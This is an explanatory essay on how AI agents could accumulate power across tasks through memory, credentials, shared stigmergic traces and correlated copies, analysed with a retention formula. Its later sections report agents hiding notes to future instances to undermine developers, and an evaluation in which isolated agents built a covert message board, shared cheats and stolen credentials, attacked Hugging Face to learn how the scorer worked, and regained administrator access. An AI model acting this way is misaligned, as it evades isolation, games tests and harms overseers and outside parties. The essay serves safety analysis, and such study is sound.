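# Persistence across tasks as a precondition for AI agents accumulating power

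## Agents, tasks and what can outlast a task

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it take actions as well as produce text. It can query a database, edit a file, send an email or make a payment, then use the result to choose its next step. Developers mostly build and test agents one task at a time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the agent receives a task, reasons about it, calls tools, returns an answer and resets, losing whatever it learned.

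An agent that forgets everything and hands back every resource at the end of each task seems unable to build up power. Whether it can depends on persistence, which means that something usable survives the end of a task. This could be a memory, a password, money, a running copy of the agent or a reputation.

### The parts of an agent system

It is natural to credit everything an agent does to the model inside it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that the proper unit of study is a configured system, which they write as

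S = (M, H, E, U).

M is the model, a trained network that turns text into further text. H is the harness, the software around the model. It builds the text that the model reads, runs the tools, stores any memory, holds the passwords and keys, and determines when the work stops. E is the environment, the systems in which the agent's actions take effect. U is the agent's principal, the user or institution that sets the objective and delegates the authority to act.

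Suppose a firm uses an agent to reconcile its supplier invoices every week. The firm rents the model from an AI company. The harness is a program that feeds the model invoices and purchase orders and carries out its requests. The environment includes the firm's ledger and its mailbox. The firm is the principal. Zhu and Cai distinguish the people who authorise an agent's work from those who bear its consequences, so the suppliers are not principals, even though a wrongly disputed invoice costs them money.

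Each part supplies something the others cannot. A firm can give a weak model broad credentials or a strong model no authority to act. Zhu and Cai also cite SWE-agent, a coding system that showed how much the available commands and feedback can affect the performance of an unchanged model. Persistence can also differ between the parts, since a model with no trace of last week's work can run in a harness that has a complete record of it.

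### One task from start to finish

A task is a piece of work with a stated end. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "episodic task" for work organised around a bounded objective, which directs the agent's steps and determines what information is relevant and when the work is complete. "Reconcile this week's invoices" is such an objective.

In the simplest case, the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed throughout the task. The harness assembles a context, which is all the text the model will read: standing instructions, the week's assignment, descriptions of the available tools, and the first batch of invoices. The model then makes a request, perhaps for the purchase order that matches a particular invoice. The harness runs the query, adds the answer to the context and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model signals that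 it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. The harness then returns a list of matched invoices and a shorter list of disputed ones, and discards the context. The final step is teardown, which destroys the computing environment the agent worked in, including its files and processes.

An episodic agent is one whose harness discards its working state and returns its resources in this way whenever a task ends. The weights remain, but they existed before the task, may serve many other customers, and contain nothing from this firm's invoices.

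Ding and colleagues explain why designers find this arrangement convenient. If nothing carries over between tasks, a designer can reason about safety one task at a time. The agent is then behaving well if its current prompt is clean and its tool calls are authorised, regardless of its past. That argument no longer works once stored state can influence or authorise a later action.

Even in the simplest case, though, the result of the work lies outside the agent. *StateAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary computer programs, with a separate check on the stored data before the agent may finish. In one instance the agent was importing 14 calendar events, and the check found that only 8 had reached the calendar's store. The model's account of the work is separate from the state of the environment, so discarding that account does not undo changes to the environment.

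### Long-running and persistent agents

A single task may take an agent several runs, where a run is one stretch of activity between waking and stopping. *Long-running agents*, Cloudflare's guide for developers on its platform, describes an agent as something that exists continuously but runs intermittently. A message, an email or a scheduled alarm wakes the agent, and the platform loads its saved state from a database. After about two minutes without activity, the agent goes back to sleep and uses no computing power until the next event. Saved state, database tables and schedules survive the sleep, but variables held only in working memory, running timers and unanswered network requests are lost.

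An agent that has to wait for a result can lose the context it needs to use it. Cloudflare gives the example of a project-management agent that starts an automated software test lasting 20 minutes. By the time the result arrives, the original prompt and the model's chain of reasoning are no longer in working memory. The developer can have the harness replay the whole conversation to the model, or save a short note before the agent sleeps of what it was doing and what to do with the result. Cloudflare considers a third method, a written plan with the current step marked, the most robust.

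Long tasks also produce more text than a model can take in at once. *StateAct* allows the main agent up to 200 turns in a single task. When the context is nearly full, its harness replaces the oldest part of the history with a summary. It keeps a checklist outside the message history and reinserts it at every turn, so that summarising doesn't remove the plan. It also hands pieces of the work to helper agents, which start with a fresh context and return a brief report. These mechanisms all preserve information for one objective, and they could all disappear when that objective is met.

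An agent can therefore run for a long time without being persistent. Dou and colleagues use "long-horizon" for the extent of work within one task and "long-lived" for a setting that spans many tasks. They report that developers have kept agents running for tens of hours on a single complex task, although progress often levels off during such runs. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, similarly distinguishes an agent that works for days towards one objective and then terminates from persistent operation, in which state can remain afterwards and affect later activity.

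Ding and colleagues supply a test that works in both directions. An agent that runs once a day counts as persistent if what it does depends on durable state from earlier days. One that runs without a break but clears all its state between requests is episodic. They set three conditions for a persistent system:

- it has an identity that continues across sessions or restarts;
- it maintains durable state of its own, which it can change;
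- it can use that state in later action.

Dou and colleagues set a stricter test than Ding and colleagues. They still class an agent that keeps long-term memory and reuses what it has learned as an "agent in the small" if everything it keeps is subordinate to whichever task is active. They reserve the larger category for systems that treat the conditions shared by many tasks as something to manage in their own right. For example, preparing one report is an episodic task, while correcting a preference that will govern all future reports is a "lifecycle task". This distinction is useful for software architects. Ding and colleagues' looser test is better for studying the accumulation of power, because a password that still works next month is useful to an agent whether or not anyone designed the agent to work beyond its current task.

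### Six kinds of persistence

Zhu and Cai distinguish six kinds of persistence and object to treating it as a single capability. The examples below apply their categories to the invoice agent.

| Kind | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The conversation, from one turn to the next | A clerk asks a follow-up question without repeating the first |
| Task | An unfinished piece of work, through a pause | The agent stops while a supplier looks for a missing order, and resumes when the reply comes |
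| Episodic memory | Observations and reflections from earlier encounters | A note records that one supplier billed twice in March |
| Skill | Executable procedures learned in earlier tasks | A script written for one supplier's odd file format works again the next week |
| Environmental | The state of the world outside the agent's view | A corrected entry stays in the ledger |
| Authority | Credentials or permission to act | The mailbox password still works after the reconciliation is done |

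The word "episodic" can be confusing because an episodic agent keeps no episodic memory after its task ends. Episodic memory, a term from psychology, means memory of particular events.

Interaction persistence and task persistence can both exist entirely within one task, and an episodic agent may have plenty of each. The other four kinds can carry over from one task to the next. Environmental persistence does not require the agent to remember anything, since the ledger stays corrected regardless of what the harness deletes.

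Zhu and Cai take their examples mostly from research systems. In Generative Agents, 25 simulated characters kept streams of memories, reflected on them and planned their days in a world resembling the computer game *The Sims*. Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, saved working code to a library and reused it later. These systems had lasting memory or skills, but neither gives an agent a legitimate, recurring right to act on anyone's behalf.

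Zhu and Cai's main point about the list is therefore that durable permission creates a qualitatively different risk from durable memory. When an agent runs on a schedule and can repeatedly change live systems, a policy may change after it receives permission, an assumption behind the permission may expire, or its actions may come to affect people nobody had in mind. Suppose the invoice agent's notes give the wrong payment terms for a supplier. The notes alone lead to a bad recommendation, which somebody may catch. With a working login, the agent can send the wrong demand to the supplier, and it could do so even if its notes were blank. Zhu and Cai want standing permissions to have explicit renewal conditions, a means of revocation, budget limits, checkpoints and audit records. They make the harness responsible for revoking access when a task ends.

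This argument concerns kinds of risk, and Zhu and Cai do not measure how often either kind causes harm. The two kinds are also not fully separate. Ding and colleagues point to work in which routine interactions, stored in an agent's long-term state, gradually made the agent less likely to ask for confirmation and widened the range of actions it would take. Memory can therefore change how an agent uses a permission that nobody has altered. Researchers have also given permission less attention. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 160 dealt with whether stored state can be revised or allowed to decay, and only 72 with who or what permits it to influence an action. They present the collection as an overview of the literature, not a complete count.

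### Power and carried stock

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, through resources, access or influence over others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the general idea a mathematical form. An agent in some situation has various strategies open to it. Each strategy leads to what decision theorists call a lottery, a set of possible final outcomes with a probability attached to each. Let L(A) stand for all the lotteries available to the agent in situation A, and L(B) for those available in situation B. In Tarsney's simplest sense, A gives the agent more power than B if

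L(B) ⊂ L(A),

that is, if everything the agent could bring about from B it could also bring about from A, and there is at least one further lottery that only A makes available. A stricter version requires A to widen the agent's options in every direction. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power might do this, since they help with almost any aim, though he concedes that the claim involves a good deal of idealisation.

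Survival fits the same scheme. A destroyed agent has one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. An episodic agent is in much the same position when its task ends. If its principal starts it again, it begins with what the principal supplies for the new task.

Some situations cannot be ranked this way. Suppose the invoice agent loses its mailbox login and gains a second server. It can now do some things it could not do before but can no longer do others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney proves more generally that no notion of power that agents with most final goals would have reason to pursue can rank every pair of situations. Claims that an agent's power has grown are therefore clearest when the agent keeps what it had and adds to it.

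Carried stock is what an agent, or a group of agents, can still use after a task has ended. Much can outlast a task without being part of that stock. Ding and colleagues use "inert" for state that a system writes but never reads. For example, a log of the invoice agent's emails that only the firm's auditors can open is inert for the agent, though the auditors may find it very useful.

### What the invoice agent touches

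The products needed for the invoice agent's job exist. For example, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces agents that run on a schedule, as well as vaults for environment variables, the settings from which programs often read passwords and keys.

Every Monday the harness starts the agent with a new batch of invoices. The agent keeps notes on the suppliers, recording that one rounds its totals and another tends to send duplicates at the end of a quarter. It reads and sends messages through a login to the firm's accounts mailbox. Its comparisons run on a server the firm rents by the month. Each week it may spend up to a fixed limit on small corrections or a company-records search without asking anyone. In a busy week it starts a helper agent to chase missing purchase orders. After months of accurate and courteous messages from the same address, the suppliers answer the agent's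 questions quickly and accept most of its corrections without telephoning the firm.

The harness holds the notes and the login. The server and the helper may be running somewhere else, and the trust is in the minds of suppliers who never gave the agent any authority. On Friday the reconciliation is complete and the harness deletes the context. Which of the notes, the login, the server, the unspent money, the helper and the trust are still there the following Monday, and who can use them?

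## What accumulation across tasks requires

If the firm ran the invoice agent as a purely episodic one, the agent would have none of these things on Monday. The firm could easily delete the notes and stop the server, but the suppliers would go on trusting the agent's email address until the firm changed it. Drexler (2019) makes the fullest case for building AI out of pieces this limited in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

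### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, was responding to the view of advanced AI as a single agent with a long-range goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that many different final goals would give such an agent reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its abilities. Drexler's alternative is a large collection of AI services, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, that together would cover every task people want done, including developing new services. Each service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". *AI Services (CAIS)*, on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. A service can still be an agent that acts in the world, as a self-driving car does, but the car's trip ends at the passenger's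 address.

Drexler argues that for an agent with a bounded task, gathering resources for the long term "would offer no net benefit, and indeed, would waste resources". Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it, and greater intelligence would not widen that goal. Developers who want fast, cheap systems will therefore tend to select against gathering resources for the long term, and even against planning to do so.

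Drexler also notes that computer systems, unlike people, do not by default "accumulate state changes over time". Developers can apply the same fixed, "memory-free" copy of a system to one problem after another. He recommends this to prevent collusion between AI systems, because a system with no memory of past dealings cannot build up an understanding with another.

An episodic agent that takes only what its task needs and begins every task unchanged has nothing that could accumulate from one task to the next. This is an inference from two of Drexler's points, and he never states it himself. Whether training produces agents with such confined goals is a separate question.

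### The retention formula

Suppose an agent gains an amount *a* in every task and keeps a fraction *r*, the retention rate, of everything it holds when the task ends. Its carried stock after task *n* is

C(n) = r(C(n − 1) + a), with C(0) = 0.

The agent enters the task with C(n − 1), adds *a*, and then loses a fraction 1 − r of the total. As the stock grows, the loss at the end of each task grows with it, until the agent loses as much as it gains. Setting C(n) equal to C(n − 1) gives the level at which growth stops, for any *r* below 1:

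C = ar/(1 − r).

With a = 1, the stock develops like this:

| Retention rate r | After 10 tasks | After 100 tasks | After 1,000 tasks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 62.8 | 99.0 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 95.1 | 632 | 999 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |

The top row shows an episodic agent, for which the number of tasks makes no difference. An agent that loses a tenth of its stock with each task does little better, since its stock never exceeds 9. Small reductions in loss matter far more near the bottom of the table, where cutting the loss from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the limit from 99 to 999.

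These differences take a long time to appear. After ten tasks, an agent with r = 0.99 has 9.5 units and one that loses nothing has 10. A developer who tested both for ten tasks could easily miss that only the first has a ceiling.

The formula also measures time in tasks rather than days. The weekly invoice agent would need 19 years to complete 1,000 tasks, while an agent that finishes one every hour would need six weeks. When losses depend on elapsed time, as with a password that expires after 90 days, the hourly agent also loses much less between tasks. Holding *a* constant is a simplification, since a larger stock might help an agent gain more.

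### The invoice agent, item by item

The things the invoice agent handles would survive at different rates. The rates below are invented, and one unit of any item is the amount that one week's work adds. The last row assumes that the agent also opens an account on a supplier's billing website each week.

| Item | r | Reason for the loss | After 52 weeks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspent money | 0 | The firm resets the budget every Monday | 0 | 0 |
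| Helper agents | 0.5 | The harness stops half of them each Friday | 1.0 | 1 |
| Files on the server | 0.75 | A clean-up program deletes a quarter each week | 3.0 | 3 |
| Notes on suppliers | 0.9 | Suppliers change their formats and terms | 9.0 | 9 |
| Suppliers' trust | 0.98 | Staff leave and forget | 31.9 | 49 |
| Website accounts | 0.999 | Suppliers very rarely close one | 50.6 | 999 |

If a week's worth of each item were equally useful, the website accounts would make up just over half of the total after a year and 94 per cent of it in the limit. The agent does not need to gain accounts quickly for this to happen. If a week's notes were worth ten times as much as a week's accounts, the notes would stay well ahead for more than a year, but they would level off at the value of 90 weeks' accounts, and the accounts would overtake them in the 95th week.

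When both retention rates are below 1, the item with lower retention can still accumulate more if its gains are large enough. Here, a week's notes would have to be worth more than 111 weeks' worth of accounts. Only an item with r = 1 is certain to overtake everything else eventually. Still, a firm that checked what its agent gained most of each week would be watching the notes while the accounts accumulated.

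The mailbox login doesn't fit the table because the firm issues it only once, so it can persist but not accumulate. For an all-or-nothing item like this, *r* is the probability that it survives to the next task. At r = 0.999, the login has a 95 per cent chance of still working after a year.

### Many agents and one stock

Now take 100 agents doing the same kind of work, each with a = 1 and r = 0.9. If they keep separate stocks, each levels off at 9. The total is 900, but no agent can use more than its own share. If they put everything into one pool, the pool gains N × a in each round of tasks, where N is the number of agents, and levels off at

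Nar/(1 − r) = 900.

Every agent can then draw on the whole 900, including one that has never completed a task. This is the best case for pooling, because a hundred agents that all learn the same fact add only one fact to the pool, and two agents can't spend the same money.

Drexler uses self-driving cars, which Tesla was then building at a rate of about 100,000 a year, to explain why pooled learning works so well. The cars learn collectively through a central development process, which uses their experience to train new software, then tests it and sends it out to them. N cars gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car is 1/N of the total. Drexler concludes that a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. His proposed design services similarly store finished designs in a shared library for later tasks to build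 on.

The retention rate is therefore a property of a stock, which may outlast the agents that gathered it. Accumulation requires something to persist, but it need not be the agent. Even agents with no memory or shared database can leave useful traces in their surroundings.

Drexler accepts much of this. He describes self-preservation and resource acquisition as "tropisms" of a whole economy of AI services, meaning tendencies that arise from local incentives without any one agent planning them. Services that people value attract resources and avoid being scrapped. He also expects the organisations that use bounded services to pursue power and resources for themselves. A great deal of power and resources can therefore accumulate around a bounded agent even if, as he argues, the agent itself has no reason to accumulate them. He warns, though, against treating the whole economy as a single agent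 with a will.

### Acquiring, finding and using

Persistence alone does not produce a stock. If *a* is zero, C(n) is zero whatever the retention rate. Even if a harness preserved an agent's files forever, the agent would gain nothing from tasks in which it learned nothing new and received no new access.

A later run must also be able to find what an earlier one left. If the accounts on the suppliers' websites still work but nobody recorded which suppliers they were for or what the passwords were, the next run can't use them. If a run can find only one item in ten, a stock of 99 is about as useful to it as a fully indexed stock of 10. Drexler's design library depends on this step too, since his services index each design before storing it.

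The item must then be useful in the current task. A website account is useless during a task where the harness blocks internet access. The agent also has to use the item, which depends on its goals as well as its abilities.

### One long task, or one decisive act

Accumulation across tasks requires a retention rate (r) above zero for at least one item. This follows from arithmetic, so no experiment could overturn it, but it does not imply that an agent with r = 0 is always weak.

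The formula applies retention only when a task ends. Until then, the harness normally leaves the agent's files, logins and money in place. An agent can therefore accumulate as much in a single task of 1,000 steps as in 1,000 short tasks with r = 1. If it gained one unit per step, it would hold 1,000 units by the end of the task and lose them all at teardown.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, raised an early form of this problem after several conversations with Drexler. Many separate services would need a coordinator, and Ngo thought that one in charge of large projects would probably need "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor complex plans. He expected Drexler to answer that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about whether such a coordinator could compete with an undivided one.

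Drexler's definition excludes endless tasks because a service works in bounded time, but that bound could be ten years. A time limit prevents accumulation only if it is short compared with the time an agent needs to build up resources. The definition's separate limit on resources caps how much an agent can hold, however long its task lasts.

An agent may also do great damage without accumulating power. An invoice agent that could edit the firm's supplier records might replace every supplier's bank details in a single run on Monday. It would be using power the firm gave it at the start of the task, and teardown on Friday would come too late. Drexler gives a larger example, in which developers train a system to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts and give it internet access. The system might bet on falling share prices and then crash a power grid.

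These cases refute the claim that an agent needs persistence to have power, but not the claim that it needs persistence to accumulate power across tasks. If the attack on the grid makes the agent stronger in its next task, something has survived from the attack, such as the money in the accounts, and the retention rate for that item was above zero.

### Will developers keep agents bounded?

Developers choose how much an agent keeps between tasks, and Drexler's critics expect competition to push them towards more capable and less bounded designs. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives the best-known version of this economic argument. Gwern argues that when a "tool AI" only supplies information and leaves every action to a person, the person becomes the bottleneck. If human approval takes half the time of each trade at a high-speed trading firm, even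 an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed. Human involvement can also lower quality. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games in chess tournaments where people played with computer assistance.

Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as faster, because they can learn which data to study, how long to work on a problem and how to use long-term memory. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, since an agent can always choose to take no action and do whatever the tool would have done.

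Most of this concerns systems that cannot act, whereas Drexler's services can. The short proof extends naturally to persistence, since an agent can always ignore its memory. But Gwern's version assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and an agent with a memory would similarly have to learn when its notes were out of date. The proof also leaves out the drawbacks of memory, which for a firm would include the risk that somebody steals a stored password.

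Ngo argues more directly for continuity. While writing his critique, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how separate services would divide up that understanding or pass it between them. He also thought it inefficient to build many services that needed the same mental abilities when one system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. And he argued that if a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive. It may then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value.

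Drexler replies that customers pay for results, and no single result requires every ability. He concedes that the need for speed will push people to hand some decisions to AI, as in financial trading and missile defence. But he expects them to keep control of long-term strategy, because an AI that can make an excellent decision can also give a person excellent options to choose from.

His account of pooled learning is a better answer on memory. If a central process learns from a million agents at once, competition gives developers little reason to let each agent learn alone. Pooling works well for driving, where one car's experience is useful to every other car. It works less well for the invoice agent, whose notes concern one firm's suppliers and may be confidential. Even where pooling works better, it produces a large, persistent stock of knowledge that bounded agents can use.

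Drexler returned to the dispute in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), after the arrival of large language models. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable than systems of task-focused ones, and he described persistent existence as vital for organisms but optional for AI. He also conceded that language models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably build them. Developers can leave persistence out, but at least one leading developer, Anthropic, has chosen to offer it through scheduled agents with vaults for stored credentials.

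## How memoryless agents can leave something behind

Suppose the firm does leave persistence out, so the invoice agent starts every Monday with a blank context and no notes. One week the agent discovers that a supplier rounds its totals, and it writes this in the comment field of a purchase order to explain a small discrepancy to the clerks. The comment stays in the firm's records, so the next agent to open that order learns about the rounding even though it has no memory of earlier weeks.

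### Traces in the surroundings

Biologists call this kind of indirect coordination stigmergy. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word to explain how termites build nests. A termite adds material where others have already built, without receiving any message from them. A single organism can also respond to its own traces. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no brain, but as it crawls it leaves a trail of slime that serves as an external record of where it has been. It tends to avoid ground the slime already covers, which helps it get out of dead ends.

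*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) describes the researcher Francis Heylighen's general account, which has four parts: an agent that acts, a medium in which traces persist, the trace itself, and a rule linking the trace to later actions. For the invoice agent, the medium is the firm's database, the trace is the comment, and the rule is that an agent reads the comments on an order before disputing it. A trace can be a signal, like the comment or an ant's scent trail, or the work itself, like a half-corrected ledger or a half-built column that prompts a termite to continue it.

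Developers use stigmergy deliberately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as places where language-model agents coordinate this way. In *Instant Software Factories* (2026), agents that run on a schedule maintain a piece of software together. Some look for problems and file reports, others propose fixes, and a manager agent assigns work through a shared board. An agent in such a system could forget everything between runs and still resume work by reading the board.

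### Using another agent's notes

Those agents know that they share a workspace. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested agents that hadn't been told this. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to store intermediate results, which the instructions presented as each agent's own. Two agents each had half of one problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither knew the other's number, so neither could find the answer (34 × 39 = 1,326) alone.

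With a shared store, both agents gave the correct answer in 49 of 50 runs. Another researcher independently built a second version of the experiment from a written protocol, and in that version both agents were correct in 47 of 50 runs. When the store looked the same but was private, they never succeeded in either version.

An ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting" strongly affected whether agents read one another's entries. Without it, the number of runs in which agents built on GPT-6 Astra did so fell from 50 to 1. These agents still looked at the store when they started, but had stopped by the time a useful entry appeared. Models also differed in whether they wrote down intermediate results at all.

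This experiment ran its agents side by side, so it doesn't directly test whether one run can help a later one. In a variation that comes close, the researchers put the missing value in the store before the agents started, and all four models they tested this way retrieved it. Abrahamsson and colleagues also describe work by Pal, Wang and Buehler in which agents in a simulated world left devices that later agents copied and improved. In both cases the later agent needed only access to the right place and a reason to look there, not memory of its own.

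None of this requires an agent to intend its notes for anyone else, but at least one model apparently did. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes findings from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested an early version of the model. Apollo found cases in which the model left hidden notes to future instances of itself in an attempt to undermine its developers' intentions, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

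### Copies that make the same choice

Agents can also act together without leaving any trace. Copies of one model have identical weights, so they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Suppose two copies must each pick one of 1,000 file names, with no way to communicate. If each name is equally likely, they match once in 1,000 attempts. If the model picks one particular name 60 per cent of the time, the chance that both copies pick it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. In general, the chance of a match is

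p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²,

where each *p* is the probability that the model picks a given name.

For example, two agents in the arithmetic experiment were solving separate problems about number sequences and happened to save their results under the same name, "eighth_term", so the second overwrote the first. A match was likely because the agents shared a model and both problems asked for the eighth term.

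Abrahamsson and colleagues cite experiments by Hayler and colleagues in which agents built on leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reviews research that found models could coordinate without a communication channel when told that their counterparts ran the same model, though this worked less well with more than a few interchangeable agents. Copies don't need to reason about one another to coordinate, since having the same habits can be enough.

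This weakens Drexler's case for memory-free copies as a safeguard against collusion, since copies may act as if they had an agreement from the start. But they still cannot pass on news this way. If one copy discovers a password on Monday, another copy won't know it on Tuesday just by having the same weights. In the retention formula, correlated choice adds nothing to *a*. But it can help agents find what others have left, because a copy is likely to look where another copy would have put it.

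It is hard to tell from the outside which of these processes has occurred. Lütje studied agents in an OpenAI evaluation. Between 24 May and 2 July 2026, the agents wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki for German-speaking programmers, and within a day they had converged on common formats for their messages. They might have copied the formats from existing pages or arrived at them independently. Among newcomers that did not use a certain marker at first, 40.2 per cent of those that later adopted it had previously requested pages containing it, compared with 31.7 per cent of those that never adopted it. Lütje first took this as evidence of copying, then withdrew the claim because similar habits and the agents' choice of pages could also explain the difference.

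### The Hugging Face incident

Both processes seem to have occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a separate computing environment without direct internet access, but the agents shared an internal service for installing software packages.

Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

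Most of the trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents' activity in the package service and left a request for help there as a folder name. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting on the board.

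The agents exchanged questions, test results, code, ways to cheat and login details for Hugging Face accounts. About ten hours after the board began, its founder encountered a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then skipped a check that the founder had already made. It later assigned work to other agents. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received assignments that originated with it.

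The board could also preserve information that an agent's own context lost. The agents' environments sometimes reset, which could return an agent's memory to an earlier point. Some agents seem to have kept backup notes on the board for this reason. Others set up automatic messages to the board that would arrive after they had submitted their work and stopped running, when they could not benefit from the messages themselves.

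The July board followed an earlier one from May. OpenAI traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day. OpenAI's investigators found cases in training where an agent had first written notes as external memory, or just to test a system, and others had then found them and inferred that other agents were present. The May board lasted until 6 July, when OpenAI rebuilt the package service after an outage and the rebuild erased the messages.

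The agents had a new board by 8 July. Five hours after it came into use, another agent that didn't know about it set up what became the main board. Agents also invented personal mailboxes twice within about five hours, apparently independently. METR suggests that they could understand each other's very terse messages because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Similar models making similar choices is only part of the explanation, though. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. This had already changed the model's weights, so the tendency to write messages survived the rebuild that erased them.

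Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the leading attack coordinators METR identified, but their messages stayed on the board. A later group of agents found the board and adopted a method its earlier users had developed for proving who had written a message. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents built on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI disabled the parts of the service that held the main board, which had lasted about 12 days.

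### The scorer and the question of power

METR concludes that an attack by 700 agents on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at understanding the scorer, the program that would mark the agents' work, although it looks like an attempt to gain power. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without completing the tasks. They believed the scorer would read the record of each run and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method, and they hoped data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI had implemented no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

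METR's team examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. These figures are uncertain because an AI model did the classification and the team had no time to check it carefully. The team relied throughout on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident.

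METR's account contains little evidence that the agents wanted power for its own sake or for use after the test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, still called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader of the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a simpler explanation: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that.

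Both can be right, because a stock can accumulate without anyone valuing it as an end. The agents wanted better tools and wider access in order to pass a test, and many shared what they found even when sharing didn't help with their own tasks. Some even risked failing in order to give the others information. The clearest evidence of accumulation comes from 19 July, when agents in a separate run used what others had left to regain access they would otherwise have had to win from scratch. In Tarsney's terms, the earlier agents' work had enlarged the set of outcomes open to the later agents.

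How much the agents had accumulated is much less certain than the number of messages might suggest. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and some of them noticed that their credentials had stopped working. METR believes that the group did things that even a very long-running agent probably could not have done alone. But by 13 July the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

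Lütje's study of the wiki gives further reason for caution, since agents can produce a very large archive that adds little to what they can do. He grouped the agents into cohorts and could follow the progress of 510 of them. He found no robust link between coordinating and making more progress, even in the few cases where a cohort had demonstrably received an answer before reaching the question. Those cases were too few to rule out a substantial benefit, and he could measure only progress through the questions, not whether the answers were correct.

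### What isolation has to cover

Deleting an agent's context and files removes only the copies inside its own environment. For forgetting to be complete, later agents must be unable to read anything an earlier agent could change, including file and folder names, cached web pages, and labels on stored items, which can all hold messages. The arithmetic experiment showed that telling each agent its storage is private does not make it so. OpenAI has since removed the package service from the environment where these agents ran, and requires high-risk code to run in separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation.

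A developer may be unable to delete what an agent leaves outside the developer's own systems. The wiki belonged to somebody else, and during the July incident some agents exchanged files through an external service and datasets on Hugging Face. An agent that can post on the open internet can leave a note wherever a later agent might look. Isolating an agent also requires stopping any program it has set to run after its task ends.

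The results of the work are harder to deal with. The firm uses the invoice agent to correct the ledger, and next week's agent needs the corrected version. The firm could stop agents from reading comments, or have a clerk approve each one, but the ledger itself would still carry information from one week to the next. To prevent this completely, the firm would have to keep later agents from using the results, which would defeat the purpose of most office work.

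Even perfect isolation would not stop copies of a model from making the same choice, because they all have the same weights. Using different models would probably make the choices less similar, if Hayler and colleagues' results hold outside games. The developer would also have to keep the agents' outputs out of later training data, or what one generation of agents wrote could reach the next through its weights.

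## Goals that reach past the end of a task

When the invoice agent explained a rounding difference in a comment, it was doing that week's work and didn't need to care about the following week. But hiding a password in a file for later use takes a little time and risks discovery, and the benefit comes only after the task has ended. An agent would need a reason to do this, such as a goal that extends beyond the task or a habit picked up in training.

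### Two meanings of "episode"

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. This seems to imply that the model learns goals that concern only what happens before the episode ends.

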